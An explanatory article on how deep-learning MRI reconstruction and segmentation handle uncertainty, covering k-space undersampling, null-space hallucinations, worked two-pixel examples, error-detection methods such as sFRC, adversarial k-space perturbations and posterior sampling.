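# Uncertainty in deep-learning MRI reconstruction and segmentation

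## From scanner data to image, outline and measurement

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces images of the inside of the body from radio signals that tissue emits in a strong magnetic field. It shows soft tissue with high contrast, but it is slow, and the patient has to lie still. Researchers and scanner makers now shorten scans by recording only part of the usual data and having a neural network (a program that learns from examples) fill in the rest. A second network often outlines an organ or lesion on the resulting image, and software calculates a measurement, such as volume, from the outline. The missing data could have had different values, so the image, the outline and the measurement are all uncertain.

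### What the scanner records

An MRI scanner collects samples of spatial frequencies one after another, and together these samples are called k-space (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*). Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns, broad and fine, in every direction. Each k-space sample gives the strength and position of one pattern. Samples near the centre of k-space carry the broad patterns, which set the overall brightness and the large shapes, while samples further out carry edges and small detail. A standard calculation called the inverse Fourier transform adds the patterns up to produce the picture. Every sample contributes to every pixel, so a missing sample never appears as a blank patch.

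Scanners usually fill k-space line by line, with radio pulses and waiting times in between. If each line takes half a second, an image of 256 lines takes a little over two minutes, and most examinations need several kinds of image. Three-dimensional scans take longer still. The heart is especially hard to scan because it beats and the patient breathes during the recording (Oscanoa, Middione and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*).

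The obvious remedy is to skip lines, which is undersampling. The acceleration factor states how many times fewer samples the scanner takes than a full scan needs, so 4× means a quarter of them. What this does to the picture depends on which lines go:

- Keeping only the centre of k-space gives a blurred, low-resolution image.
- Skipping lines at regular intervals folds shifted ghost copies of the anatomy over the original, an effect called aliasing.
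- Skipping them at random scatters the same error across the image, where it looks more like noise.

Practical sampling schemes combine these approaches. For brain scans accelerated 4×, *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) sampled every line in the central 8% of k-space and spaced the remaining lines evenly outside it.

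### The forward model

One equation describes all of this. Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues (2025), in *CUTE-MRI*, a proposal for scans that stop once a clinical measurement is precise enough, write it as

y = MFSx + n

and it reads from right to left. The image is x. A scanner picks up the signal with several receiver coils, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it, and S holds these coil sensitivities: it turns the one image into several differently shaded copies. F is the Fourier transform, which converts each copy into k-space. M is the sampling mask, a pattern of ones and zeros that keeps the lines the scanner records and deletes the others. The term n is measurement noise, and y is the data that come out. Papers often fold the three operations into a single symbol, A, and write y = Ax + n. This is the forward model, because it runs from the image to the measurements.

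Reconstruction has to work backwards from the recorded samples to the image. This is easy with a full sampling mask and little noise, but undersampling leaves too few equations. A slice of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns, while a single coil at 4× undersampling supplies only 16,384 samples. Additional coils add equations, which an older technique called parallel imaging uses, but the coils record overlapping information and so can make up for only a limited amount of undersampling. Beyond that limit, infinitely many images fit the recorded data, and the differences between them make up the null space.

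The equation is also an idealisation. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) notes that motion during the scan, errors in the sampling path and an uneven magnetic field all leave A only partly known.

### How a network fills in the rest

To choose among the images that fit, a method needs some notion of what images normally look like. Researchers used to write that notion down by hand. Compressed sensing, the best-known example, looks for an image that fits the data and that a small number of simple building blocks can describe. In the notation of Heckel and colleagues, the search minimises

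‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

where the first term measures data consistency, meaning how far the measurements that image x would produce lie from the ones the scanner recorded. R(x) is large for images that look wrong, and λ sets the balance between the two. Deep learning replaces the handwritten R with something that a network learns from past scans.

Some of the best-performing designs are unrolled networks. They take the step-by-step procedure that would solve the problem above, fix the number of steps, and put a small neural network inside each one. A common version starts from the crude image that results from treating the missing samples as zero, and then repeats

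xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηₜAᴴ(Axₜ − y) + CNNₜ(xₜ)

The term in brackets is the measurements that the current image would have produced minus the real ones. Aᴴ maps this difference from k-space back into the image, and ηₜ, which the network also learns, sets how strongly to correct for it. Together, these operations form the data-consistency step. CNNₜ is a convolutional neural network, which processes an image through small sliding filters, and it learns to remove noise and aliasing. Giannakopoulos and colleagues used 12 such rounds, with a total of 93.6 million adjustable parameters. The data-consistency step ties the image to the samples that the scanner took, but the image depends on what the network learned for the samples that the scanner skipped.

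Training usually needs fully sampled scans. Developers remove k-space lines from these scans, feed the remaining data to the network, and adjust its parameters until the output is close to the reference image computed from the full scan. Siemens did this with more than 25,000 slices for one common type of scan, according to its summary in the clearance of two new scanners (FDA, 2025). After training, a standard network of this kind is deterministic, so it produces the same single image every time it receives the same data.

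Oscanoa and colleagues describe a clinical study in which an unrolled network cut a heart scan from about 3 minutes to 0.9 but lowered image quality by half a point on a five-point scale.

Two scores dominate the testing of such networks, and both need the reference image:

- **PSNR** (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares the brightest possible pixel value with the average squared pixel error, in decibels; higher is better.
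- **SSIM** (structural similarity index) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows across the two images; identical images score 1.

Both metrics average over the whole image, so losing a small feature barely changes them. Mai and colleagues calculated the effect for an infarct (an area of tissue killed by a blocked vessel) of 100 mm³, a sphere a little under 6 mm across, in a brain of 1.2 to 1.6 litres. If a reconstruction erases the infarct, and the squared error there is a hundred times that of the surrounding brain, PSNR falls by about 0.03 decibels. This figure is calculated from a simple error model, not measured, but the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figures.

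SSIM also appears to change little. The table compares average SSIM for one type of brain image, reported by Giannakopoulos and colleagues, with the share of images fit for general diagnostic use, which they cite from an earlier study of the same network design. The two columns come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough.

| Acceleration factor | Mean SSIM, T2-weighted brain images | T2-weighted images fit for general diagnosis |
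|---|---|---|
| 4× | 0.959 | 100% |
| 6× | 0.951 | 97% |
| 8× | 0.945 | 62% |
| 10× | 0.940 | 17% |

Even so, a fall of 0.019 in the score spans the distance between a usable scan and a mostly unusable one.

### From image to outline to volume

Segmentation means giving every pixel (or voxel, its three-dimensional counterpart) a label, such as "cartilage" or "background". The usual tool is the U-Net. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (Xu, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard in biomedical imaging. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the image in stages and extracts increasingly abstract features, leaving a compressed description of the whole image in the network's narrow middle. The second half, the decoder, enlarges that description back to full size. Shrinking the image loses information about exact locations, so skip connections pass the detailed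 feature maps from each encoder stage directly to the matching decoder stage.

The version that Fischer and colleagues used halves the resolution four times while increasing the number of feature maps from 64 to 1,024, then reverses the process. A last layer gives each pixel one score per class, and the highest-scoring class becomes the label. The same design, with images instead of labels as output, is also a common starting point for reconstruction and often serves as the clean-up step inside an unrolled network.

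After that, the arithmetic is simple. If the network labels 20,000 voxels as cartilage and each voxel occupies 0.2 mm³, the cartilage volume is 4 cm³. The ejection fraction, which is central to diagnosing heart failure, requires two outlines of the heart's left ventricle. If the ventricle holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after contracting, it has pumped out 70 of the 120 ml, or 58%. An error in either outline carries over into the percentage. Many such pipelines have another weak point. Fischer and colleagues, for example, trained their segmentation network on fully sampled images and then ran it on accelerated reconstructions, so it had not been trained on images containing the reconstruction network's errors.

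The standard score for outlines is the **Dice** coefficient, which is twice the area (or volume) that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their sizes. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Dice measures overlap rather than volume, so an outline of exactly the right size in slightly the wrong place gives the correct volume but a poor Dice score.

### Ways of being uncertain

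If many images of a patient's knee fit the data, a full answer lists the possible images with a probability for each. This is the posterior distribution, p(x | y), the probability of each image x given the measurements y. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(y | x) times p(x). The first factor measures how well the image accounts for the recorded data, and the second measures how plausible the image is before considering those data. Heckel and colleagues show that the older minimisation has the same two parts, data consistency and prior knowledge, and that its solution is the single most probable image. That solution omits the rest of the distribution. A posterior sample is one image drawn from the distribution, and a model that can draw many samples gives some idea of how much the possible images vary.

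Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noisy or missing data, from epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the model itself and shrinks with more or better training data. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, a survey of the field, states that collecting more data cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty. In MRI, this applies to collecting more training scans, which will not reveal what a patient's skipped k-space lines contained, but recording those lines would. More usefully for MRI, *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* says that aleatoric uncertainty would vanish if one could observe everything with infinite precision. Choosing an acceleration factor therefore partly means choosing how much aleatoric uncertainty to accept.

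*Uncertainty Estimation and Propagation in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2023) notes that epistemic uncertainty arises, for example, when someone uses a reconstruction model outside the domain it was trained on. *Enhanced muscle MRI using deep learning* describes a vendor's network whose 25,000 training slices all came from healthy volunteers. That network could face this problem in hospitals, where most people are scanned because something may be wrong with them. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are not always easy to separate. The segmentation survey classifies ambiguous outlines as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement between the experts who draw them as epistemic, but in practice those are often the same thing.

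A stated uncertainty can itself be wrong, so its calibration needs to be checked. If a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on 100 different days, the forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 90 of them and overconfident if it rains on only 70. Similarly, if a model gives a 90% interval for cartilage volume in each of 100 patients, about 90 of those intervals should contain the true volume. The share that actually contain it is called the coverage.

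*Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* distinguishes calibration, which is a property of many predictions together, from uncertainty, which belongs to each prediction. Predictions can be well calibrated overall without being informative about individual cases. For example, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

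### Use in hospitals in 2026

Siemens, GE and Philips already ship deep-learning reconstruction on their scanners, according to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology*. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a new version of GE's AIR Recon DL for all parts of the body and patients of all ages (FDA, 2025). This type of clearance means that the FDA found the product substantially equivalent to one already on the market. GE's supporting evidence included measurements on test objects and volunteers, and one radiologist's assessment of 34 sets of images. The FDA cleared another version on 13 August 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database.

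*Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* describes one of these products, Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost, as working like the unrolled network above, with alternating data-consistency and clean-up steps. Other tools improve a finished image that is noisy or coarse because the scan was short. They can run on old scanners of any make, but they have no k-space data to check the result against.

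Acceleration is usually modest. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) reports that commercial products accelerate most kinds of scan two- to fourfold, and Giannakopoulos and colleagues give typical settings of 2× for conventional reconstruction and 4× for learned reconstruction. The time saved in a working day is smaller than those factors suggest, because patients still have to get on and off the table. In a study of 7,346 examinations that Haller et al. cite, a tool that works on finished images shortened scans by up to 53% and time in the room by up to 41%, while a k-space tool shortened scans by up to 27% and did not substantially change room time.

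The reason hospitals stop at about 4× is debatable. Giannakopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an automatic way to tell whether a reconstruction is reliable when there is no full scan to compare it with. They were proposing such a method, so they had a reason to see the problem that way. The fall in usable images beyond 6× suggests a simpler reason for caution as well.

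## Why one reconstruction hides what the scan did not measure

Part of every accelerated reconstruction comes from the scanner and part from what the network learned. The forward model defines exactly which part is which, but the finished image does not show it.

### Changes that leave no trace in the data

Leave out the noise for a moment, so that y = Ax, and let z be a change to the image for which Az = 0. Then

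A(x + z) = Ax + Az = Ax

so the scanner would record the same data from x + z as from x. All such changes together form the null space of A, which mathematicians also call its kernel. With a single coil, the null space holds every image that consists only of striped patterns the scanner skipped. For a slice of 256 × 256 pixels at 4×, that is 49,152 patterns out of 65,536.

More coils shrink the null space, but many changes to the image still produce signals too weak to stand out from the noise. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021) put these changes in a "generalised" null space in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*. They use singular value decomposition to rank image patterns by the strength of the signal each produces, and treat those below a chosen cut-off as unmeasured.

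Checking an image against the data cannot help here. The mismatch ‖A(x + z) − y‖² equals ‖Ax − y‖², so two images that differ only in the null space fit equally well, even if one of them contains a tumour. The same goes for the data-consistency step inside an unrolled network. Its correction has the form Aᴴr, where r = Ax − y is the mismatch in k-space, and for any z in the null space

⟨z, Aᴴr⟩ = ⟨Az, r⟩ = 0

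The correction is therefore orthogonal to every null-space change and cannot add or remove one. The crude starting image, Aᴴy, has no null-space content either. Any null-space content in the final image must come from the convolutional networks, no matter how many rounds of data consistency the design includes.

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps. Each step makes the image more realistic and corrects it towards the measurements, and the first change can add false content before the correction acts. The paper tests this on photographs, not on MRI.

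### What training on squared error produces

The training objective determines the null-space content if the data do not. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) gives the typical objective, which is the squared difference ‖xⱼ − f(yⱼ)‖² between the reference image xⱼ and the network's output f(yⱼ), averaged over the training scans.

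Imagine collecting every patient whose scan would give the same data y. Their true images differ, but a deterministic network has to return one image c for all of them. Let m = E[x | y] be the average of their images, which is the posterior mean. The expected squared error is then

E[‖x − c‖² | y] = E[‖x − m‖² | y] + ‖m − c‖²

The cross term vanishes because it contains the average of x − m, which is zero. The network can influence only ‖m − c‖², which is smallest when c = m. With enough training scans and a flexible enough network, training on squared error therefore pushes the output towards the posterior mean.

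The remaining term is the posterior variance, summed over the pixels. Improving the network does not reduce it, and it does not appear in the output, which has only one value per pixel.

Two pixels are enough to see what this does. Suppose a scanner measures only their sum, and the sum is 10. Of the patients with this result, 80% have the healthy image (5, 5) and 20% have a lesion that gives (8, 2). The images differ by (3, −3), which adds nothing to the sum and so lies in the null space. The posterior mean is

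0.8 × (5, 5) + 0.2 × (8, 2) = (5.6, 4.4)

This adds up to 10, so it fits the data exactly, but it matches no patient. Every patient's image shows a lesion at a fifth of the strength of a real one. The variance of the first pixel is 0.8 × 0.6² + 0.2 × 2.4² = 1.44, so its standard deviation is 1.2. A full answer for that pixel would include this standard deviation, but the network returns only the mean, 5.6.

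| Output | Squared error, healthy patient | Squared error, patient with lesion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5.6, 4.4), the posterior mean | 0.72 | 11.52 | 2.88 |
| (5, 5), the most probable image | 0 | 18 | 3.60 |
| (8, 2), the lesion image | 18 | 0 | 14.40 |

A method that looks for the most probable image returns (5, 5). That image is exactly right for four patients in five but omits the lesion in the fifth. Training on absolute instead of squared error gives each pixel's median value, which here is also (5, 5).

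In a real image, averaging over possibilities looks like blur. Some developers counter the blur with a loss that rewards realism. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network learns to tell reconstructions from real images, and the reconstruction network's loss falls when the second network mistakes a reconstruction for a real image. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, trained a GAN to sharpen computed tomography (CT) images. Its loss was the squared error plus this adversarial term, weighted by one thousandth.

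In the two-pixel example, the second network would soon learn to reject (5.6, 4.4), because no real image looks like that. This pushes the reconstruction towards (5, 5) or (8, 2). But a deterministic network produces the same image for all patients whose pixels add up to 10, so among them it either misses every lesion or adds one to every healthy patient's image. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that pursuing visual quality itself raises the risk of false detail.

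A developer could still train a second output to estimate the missing 1.2, and a model that draws several images from the posterior could show both possibilities.

### Hallucinations and why some are unavoidable

A hallucination is a false but realistic-looking detail in a reconstruction, or the realistic-looking removal of a true one. Kc and colleagues at the FDA call these additive and subtractive hallucinations. In one of their CT examples, the network's reconstruction showed two loops of bowel where the patient had one continuous loop. Radiologists can usually recognise the streaks from a metal implant as an imaging error, but it became clear that the extra loop was false only when the reconstruction was compared with the reference image.

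For a patient with the lesion, the reconstruction (5, 5) is a hallucination because it looks like a healthy patient. Not every wrong pixel value is a hallucination. Ordinary blur is not, and neither is (5.6, 4.4), although it is a large error for the same patient.

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, trace hallucinations to the null space. Removing a small detail that lies in or near the null space hardly changes the scan data. A method that correctly reconstructs the image with the detail will therefore still show it after it is removed, unless the method is extremely sensitive to small changes in its input. They trained a network to reconstruct a brain image, with a Mickey Mouse figure and a thumb drawn into it, from a simulated fivefold-accelerated scan. When they removed the figure from the image, the reconstruction still contained it. When they removed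 the thumb, the reconstruction did not, which the theory can explain if the thumb leaves a clearer trace in the measured samples.

Good results on the training scans do not rule this out. Gottschling and colleagues prove that, for any method that does well on a finite set of images, there are infinitely many wider collections containing that set on which the method hallucinates with high probability. They also prove that networks without this problem exist and that a computer can construct them if one knows in advance which images can occur, but nobody knows this for human anatomy and disease.

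A method that tries to avoid hallucinations by responding to very faint traces of a detail becomes unstable. If the two-pixel scanner also measured a thousandth of the difference between the pixels, the healthy image would produce 0 and the lesion image 0.006. To tell them apart, a method would have to turn a change of 0.006 in the data into a change of 3 in each pixel, so noise of 0.006 would make lesions appear or disappear. Gottschling and colleagues call this the accuracy–stability trade-off, and it applies to any reconstruction method, with or without a neural network.

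Iagaru and colleagues extend the theory with quantities that a computer can estimate. The feasible set of a measurement contains every realistic image that could have produced it, allowing for noise up to a given size. Its diameter is the distance between the two most different images in it. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter for any measurement. For the two-pixel scan with sum 10, the feasible set is (5, 5) and (8, 2), and its diameter is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2.

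Any single answer lies at least half a diameter from one of the two extremes, which here means an error of at least 2.1 for somebody. *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (2023) developed the general theory of such limits, for methods that return one image and for methods that return a set of them. Iagaru and colleagues work out when the error takes the form of a hallucination:

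1. Suppose the output z is realistic and fits the data. Then z is itself in the feasible set.
2. Some image x in that set is at least half a diameter away from z. If every image were closer than that, no two of them could be a full diameter apart.
3. A patient whose true image is x could have produced the same data, and would also have received z. The difference between z and x is then a realistic false detail.

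Any method whose outputs are realistic, fit the data and cluster tightly will therefore hallucinate details of up to half the diameter for some possible patient. So will any method that produces realistic images and barely responds to noise. But if the outputs are realistic and fit the data, no false detail can be larger than the worst-case kernel size.

The theorem does not apply to the posterior mean (5.6, 4.4) because it is not a realistic image, so a method can avoid hallucination by accepting blur. It also does not apply to a method that returns a wide enough spread of images. The theorem concerns what could happen to some possible patient, not how often it will happen. Lowering the limit itself requires changing the measurement, for example by recording more k-space lines.

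### Estimating the ambiguity in practice

Two short algorithms estimate the diameters from a collection of images. The first calculates the data each image would produce, finds the images that match each measurement to within the noise, and records the distance between every pair of them. The second takes the largest distance for each measurement. Since no collection contains every possible image, the estimates are normally too small, but they approach the true diameters as the collection grows. No method can have a worst-case error smaller than half the true diameter.

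Iagaru and colleagues first tried this on small pictures of handwritten digits, training a network to restore them from blurred, shrunken copies. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, no two pictures in the collection had the same shrunken copy, so the worst-case kernel size was zero, and the network restored the first 100 test pictures without a hallucination, including the digits left out of training. Hallucinations appeared when they added noise and became more frequent with more noise, so in this small problem ambiguous data did more harm than gaps in the training set.

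The automatic search failed on MRI. It used more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection of raw scans, with a simulated single coil and 8× acceleration. Even for the two slices with the most similar data, the data differed enough for a U-Net to reconstruct the details that distinguished them, so the collection contained no usable pair of brains that could not be told apart from their scan data.

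The team therefore made such pairs by hand. They copied a detail from one scan, kept only its null-space part, and blended that part into another. If the result still looks realistic, the data cannot rule out the detail. If the detail becomes unrecognisable, the scanner measured most of it, and a data-consistent method would have to show it.

A pineal cyst and added and removed blood vessels passed this test. All these changes looked realistic after pasting, and none appeared in the U-Net's reconstructions. A mass passed only in part because it left a noticeable trace in the data, its null-space part looked quite different from the original, and it was unclear whether the resulting image was realistic.

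For a larger test, the team made 2,000 pairs by swapping the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, between scans, and kept 1,686 after removing poor matches. The U-Net's worst error on a pair was seldom as low as the minimum possible, which is half the distance between the two images, but it was of the same order of magnitude. The network could reach that minimum only by returning the midpoint of the two images, and it usually returned something that matched neither image.

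These experiments show that clinically relevant details can fit almost entirely into the null space at 8× acceleration. They do not show how often this happens, because the team designed the details to be nearly invisible to the scan and the U-Net could be expected to miss them. Hospitals also use several coils and lower acceleration, which makes a cyst less likely to go unmeasured.

### Finding false details with a reference image

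Bhadra and colleagues split an image into a part that the scanner measured and a part in the generalised null space, and draw a separate error map for each. For the measured part, they compare the reconstruction with the best stable estimate from the data alone, so this map needs no reference image. For the null-space part, they subtract the true content from the reconstructed content, which does require a reference image.

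In the two-pixel example, the measured part of (5.6, 4.4) is (5, 5) and its null-space part is (0.6, −0.6). For a patient with the lesion, the true parts are (5, 5) and (3, −3). The error map for the measured part is therefore blank, and the error map for the null-space part shows −2.4 and 2.4. Without a reference image, only the blank map would be available.

Bhadra and colleagues set the null-space map to zero wherever the reconstruction has no null-space content, to avoid blaming methods that use no prior knowledge. An output of (5, 5) has no such content, so its map is empty even when the patient has a lesion. Exact zeros will be rare in real images, but a map built this way is better suited to finding what a network added than what it left out.

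Kc and colleagues point to practical obstacles as well. The maps require the exact forward model and a very large matrix calculation, and there is no general rule for how large an error has to be before it counts as a hallucination. Their alternative is scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), which compares the reconstruction with the reference image in small patches. For each patch, the computer splits both versions into striped patterns, groups these into rings from broad to fine, and calculates the correlation in each ring:

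FRC(ring) = Σ f₁f₂* / √(Σ|f₁|² × Σ|f₂|²)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of the patterns in the two versions, and the star marks a complex conjugate. The broadest patterns nearly always agree, and the finest are mostly noise, so hallucinations should show up in between. sFRC goes from broad to fine patterns and flags the patch if the correlation falls below a set level too early. Kc and colleagues decided what counts as too early using examples that experts had marked or, for MRI, one of Bhadra's maps.

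They tested this on simulated scans of four children, divided into 196 patches. The comparison included plain inverse Fourier transforms, a U-Net, and total variation, a classical method that favours images with few abrupt changes in brightness.

| Method | Acceleration factor | SSIM | Flagged patches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Fourier transform | 1× | 0.96 | 2 | 1% |
| Inverse Fourier transform | 2× | 0.95 | 22 | 11% |
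| Inverse Fourier transform | 3× | 0.92 | 60 | 31% |
| U-Net | 3× | 0.93 | 43 | 22% |
| Total variation | 3× | 0.93 | 42 | 21% |

The U-Net and total variation repaired some of the damage at 3×, but both left about twice as many flagged patches as a plain Fourier transform at 2×. Four scans are too few to compare the two methods with each other, and the U-Net was at a disadvantage because it was trained on adult brains.

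Kc and colleagues note that ordinary artefacts also trigger the test, so a flagged patch is not necessarily a hallucination. Such artefacts probably account for many of the flags on the plain Fourier images. When they reviewed the flagged patches with a medical officer, nearly all contained some anomaly, such as thickened grey matter or a missing fold. The test also missed errors, including the loss of a nerve tract running into the third ventricle in a total-variation image.

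SSIM was less informative. The U-Net scored only 0.03 below the full scan, although it had 43 flagged patches and the full scan had 2. sFRC needs a full scan for comparison, so a developer can use it to test a product, but a hospital cannot use it to check the image of a patient who had only the accelerated scan.

### Small perturbations and the record of older methods

The accuracy–stability trade-off implies that a tiny, well-chosen change to the data can produce a false detail. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) searched for such changes. They adjusted the k-space data in 150 small steps until a short white line, their chosen false detail, appeared in a network's reconstruction. They tested a U-Net and VarNet, an unrolled network, on knee and brain scans from fastMRI.

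On brain scans with several coils, the simple Fourier images before and after the attack were almost identical, with a PSNR of about 62 decibels between them. The PSNR between the two reconstructions was only 26 decibels for the U-Net and 42 for VarNet. The damage often spread well beyond the line, and in brains it tended to look like extra folds. Buğday and colleagues also compared each reconstruction with a total-variation image of the same data, hoping that a large difference would reveal the false detail, but the PSNR and SSIM were nearly the same with and without the attack.

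They conclude that ordinary noise could cause hallucinations in the same way, but the experiment does not establish this, because a change that a computer has optimised over 150 steps is very unlikely to arise by chance. Gottschling and colleagues prove that hallucinations and instabilities are "not rare events", but, as Buğday and colleagues explain, this means that their probability is above zero, and it could still be very small.

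It is also unclear whether neural networks are more sensitive to perturbations than the methods they replace. Early studies found that perturbations that ruined a network's output barely affected compressed sensing. Darestani and colleagues objected that these studies had designed the perturbations for the network, and repeated the test with perturbations designed for each method. They used ten knee images at 4× acceleration and four methods: U-Net, VarNet, compressed sensing, and a network that fits each scan separately without training data. Every method was vulnerable to the perturbations designed for it. Those designed for compressed sensing had little effect on the U-Net, and those designed for the U-Net had little effect on compressed sensing.

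This does not settle which method is most stable. The search for a damaging perturbation can miss the worst one, so a method may look robust only because the search failed to find it. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found learned methods more robust than total variation, while Buğday and colleagues judge that the literature leans the other way but has not reached a consensus.

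Ordinary small details matter more to patients than engineered noise does. Darestani and colleagues measured the error only within the marked abnormalities in 22 knee images. VarNet had the smallest error, followed by the U-Net, the untrained network and compressed sensing, the same order as for overall image quality. Going back to an older method would therefore not remove the risk of losing a lesion, and in this small sample it would increase that risk.

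### Missing data or a faulty network

The expected squared error is the sum of the posterior variance, which is the aleatoric part, and ‖m − c‖², which is the network's own error. In the two-pixel example, a network that returns the posterior mean has an average error of 2.88, all of it due to the data. A network that returns (5, 5) has an average error of 3.60, because ‖m − c‖² adds 0.72.

The training set can add to the network's share of the error. A network trained at a hospital where half of the patients with a sum of 10 have the lesion would learn to return (6.5, 3.5). If another hospital used this network on patients of whom 20% have the lesion, the average error would be 4.50, including 1.62 from the wrong mix of training cases. A data-consistency check would catch an output such as (6, 5), which adds up to 11, but it would miss this problem because the output still adds up to 10.

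Bhadra and colleagues attribute null-space hallucinations to an imperfect prior, meaning wrong assumptions about which images are likely. That is only part of the explanation, because even a network that had learned the 80:20 split perfectly would be wrong about some patients, whose group cannot be determined from their data.

Darestani and colleagues found errors of both kinds. When they trained U-Net and VarNet on knees and tested them on brains, some images kept visible aliasing, a network error that suitable training scans could reduce. In another experiment, they took 995 knee slices and selected the 100 that a separate network reconstructed worst. They then tested U-Net, VarNet, compressed sensing and an untrained network on those 100 slices. All four did worse than usual, by similar amounts, even though the last two don't learn from training scans. The researchers' explanation is that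 these slices contain more fine detail, much of which lies in the part of k-space that an accelerated scan mostly skips.

This division works for averages over many patients. If a lesion is missing from one patient's image, the network may have learned the wrong proportions, or it may have learned the right proportions and this patient is one of the 20%.

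## Drawing many reconstructions from one scan

For the two-pixel scan with a sum of 10, a complete answer is two images, (5, 5) with probability 80% and (8, 2) with probability 20%. For a real slice, too many images fit the data to list. A generative model instead produces posterior samples, which are plausible images drawn one at a time, and more probable images appear more often.

### The mean image and the uncertainty map

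Suppose a model has produced L samples for one scan, and xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the value of pixel i in sample l. The mean image and the uncertainty map are then easy to calculate:

mean: x̄ᵢ = Σₗ xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ / L

standard deviation: sᵢ = √[ Σₗ (xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ − x̄ᵢ)² / (L − 1) ]

If 16 of 20 samples show the healthy image and four show the lesion, their mean is (5.6, 4.4), the same image that training on squared error produces. The standard deviation, which a deterministic network does not output, is about 1.2 for each pixel.

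The map gives 1.2 for both pixels, but unlike the samples, it does not show that one brightens whenever the other darkens. Someone who flips through the samples can see a lesion appear and disappear.

Detecting rare possibilities takes many samples. Even a perfect model has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of producing five samples that all lack the lesion. The chance falls to 11% with ten samples and 1% with 20. Most of the experiments below use between five and 20 samples per scan, so they could easily miss anything much rarer than this lesion.

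A single sample is a poor choice if the aim is a small average error. In the two-pixel example, its expected squared error is 5.76, twice the posterior mean's 2.88, because the sample and the true image both vary around that mean. Researchers therefore usually average the samples before they calculate PSNR. The same reasoning provides a rough check on any sampler, since samples from the true posterior should differ from one another about as much as they differ from the reference image.

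### A random walk through plausible images

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a random walk that visits each region of possible images about as often as its probability warrants. One common version, Langevin sampling, repeats the step

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + γ∇log p(xₖ | y) + √(2γ) zₖ

The gradient ∇log p(xₖ | y) points in the direction in which the image's probability increases fastest, γ sets the step size, and zₖ is random noise drawn anew at each step. Without the noise, the walk would climb to a most probable image and stay there, much as compressed sensing does. By Bayes' rule, the gradient is the sum of a data part, ∇log p(y | x), which follows from the forward model, and a prior part, ∇log p(x), which must be obtained separately.

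Tezcan, Karani and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling possible reconstructions of undersampled acquisitions in MR imaging*, took the prior from a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. Theirs learned from 202,800 fully sampled brain slices. Brain images occupy only a tiny part of the space of all possible images, so a walk among codes wastes much less time on nonsense than a walk among pixel values. For each scan, the computer does the following:

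1. It encodes a reconstruction from an older method to get a starting code.
2. It takes a Langevin step towards codes that are typical of brains and whose images fit the k-space data.
3. It accepts or rejects the new code. The odds depend mainly on how probable the new code is compared with the old one, and this corrects the errors that come from taking steps of finite size. After a rejection, the old code counts again.
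4. It decodes the result and combines the image with the recorded k-space data.

The last step matters because the decoder's own images were blurred and lacked texture. At 5×, a small grey-matter structure inside the white matter was visible in some samples and missing from others. The uncertainty map was brighter at the front and back of the brain than at the sides, which makes sense because the scan had skipped lines in the front-to-back direction. No other sampling method in the comparison showed this pattern.

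This took about two hours for 10,000 samples of one single-coil slice, plus an hour to compute the starting image. Neighbouring samples in the walk resemble each other, so 10,000 of them contain much less information than 10,000 independent ones. The samples also seem too similar overall. At 5×, they differed from one another by 2.2% on average, but the reconstruction error against the reference image was 8.3%. This may be partly because the fourth step returns the average image for each code and leaves out the variation around it.

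A random walk can also work without training scans. In *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models*, Eldaly, Figini and Alexander (2026) used the hand-designed priors of compressed sensing and ran the walk on the images themselves. In tests on 50 brain images with simulated single-coil scans, the correlation between the uncertainty map and the actual error map was 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.20 to 0.40 for two unrolled networks. They conclude that this approach can describe uncertainty more reliably than deep learning.

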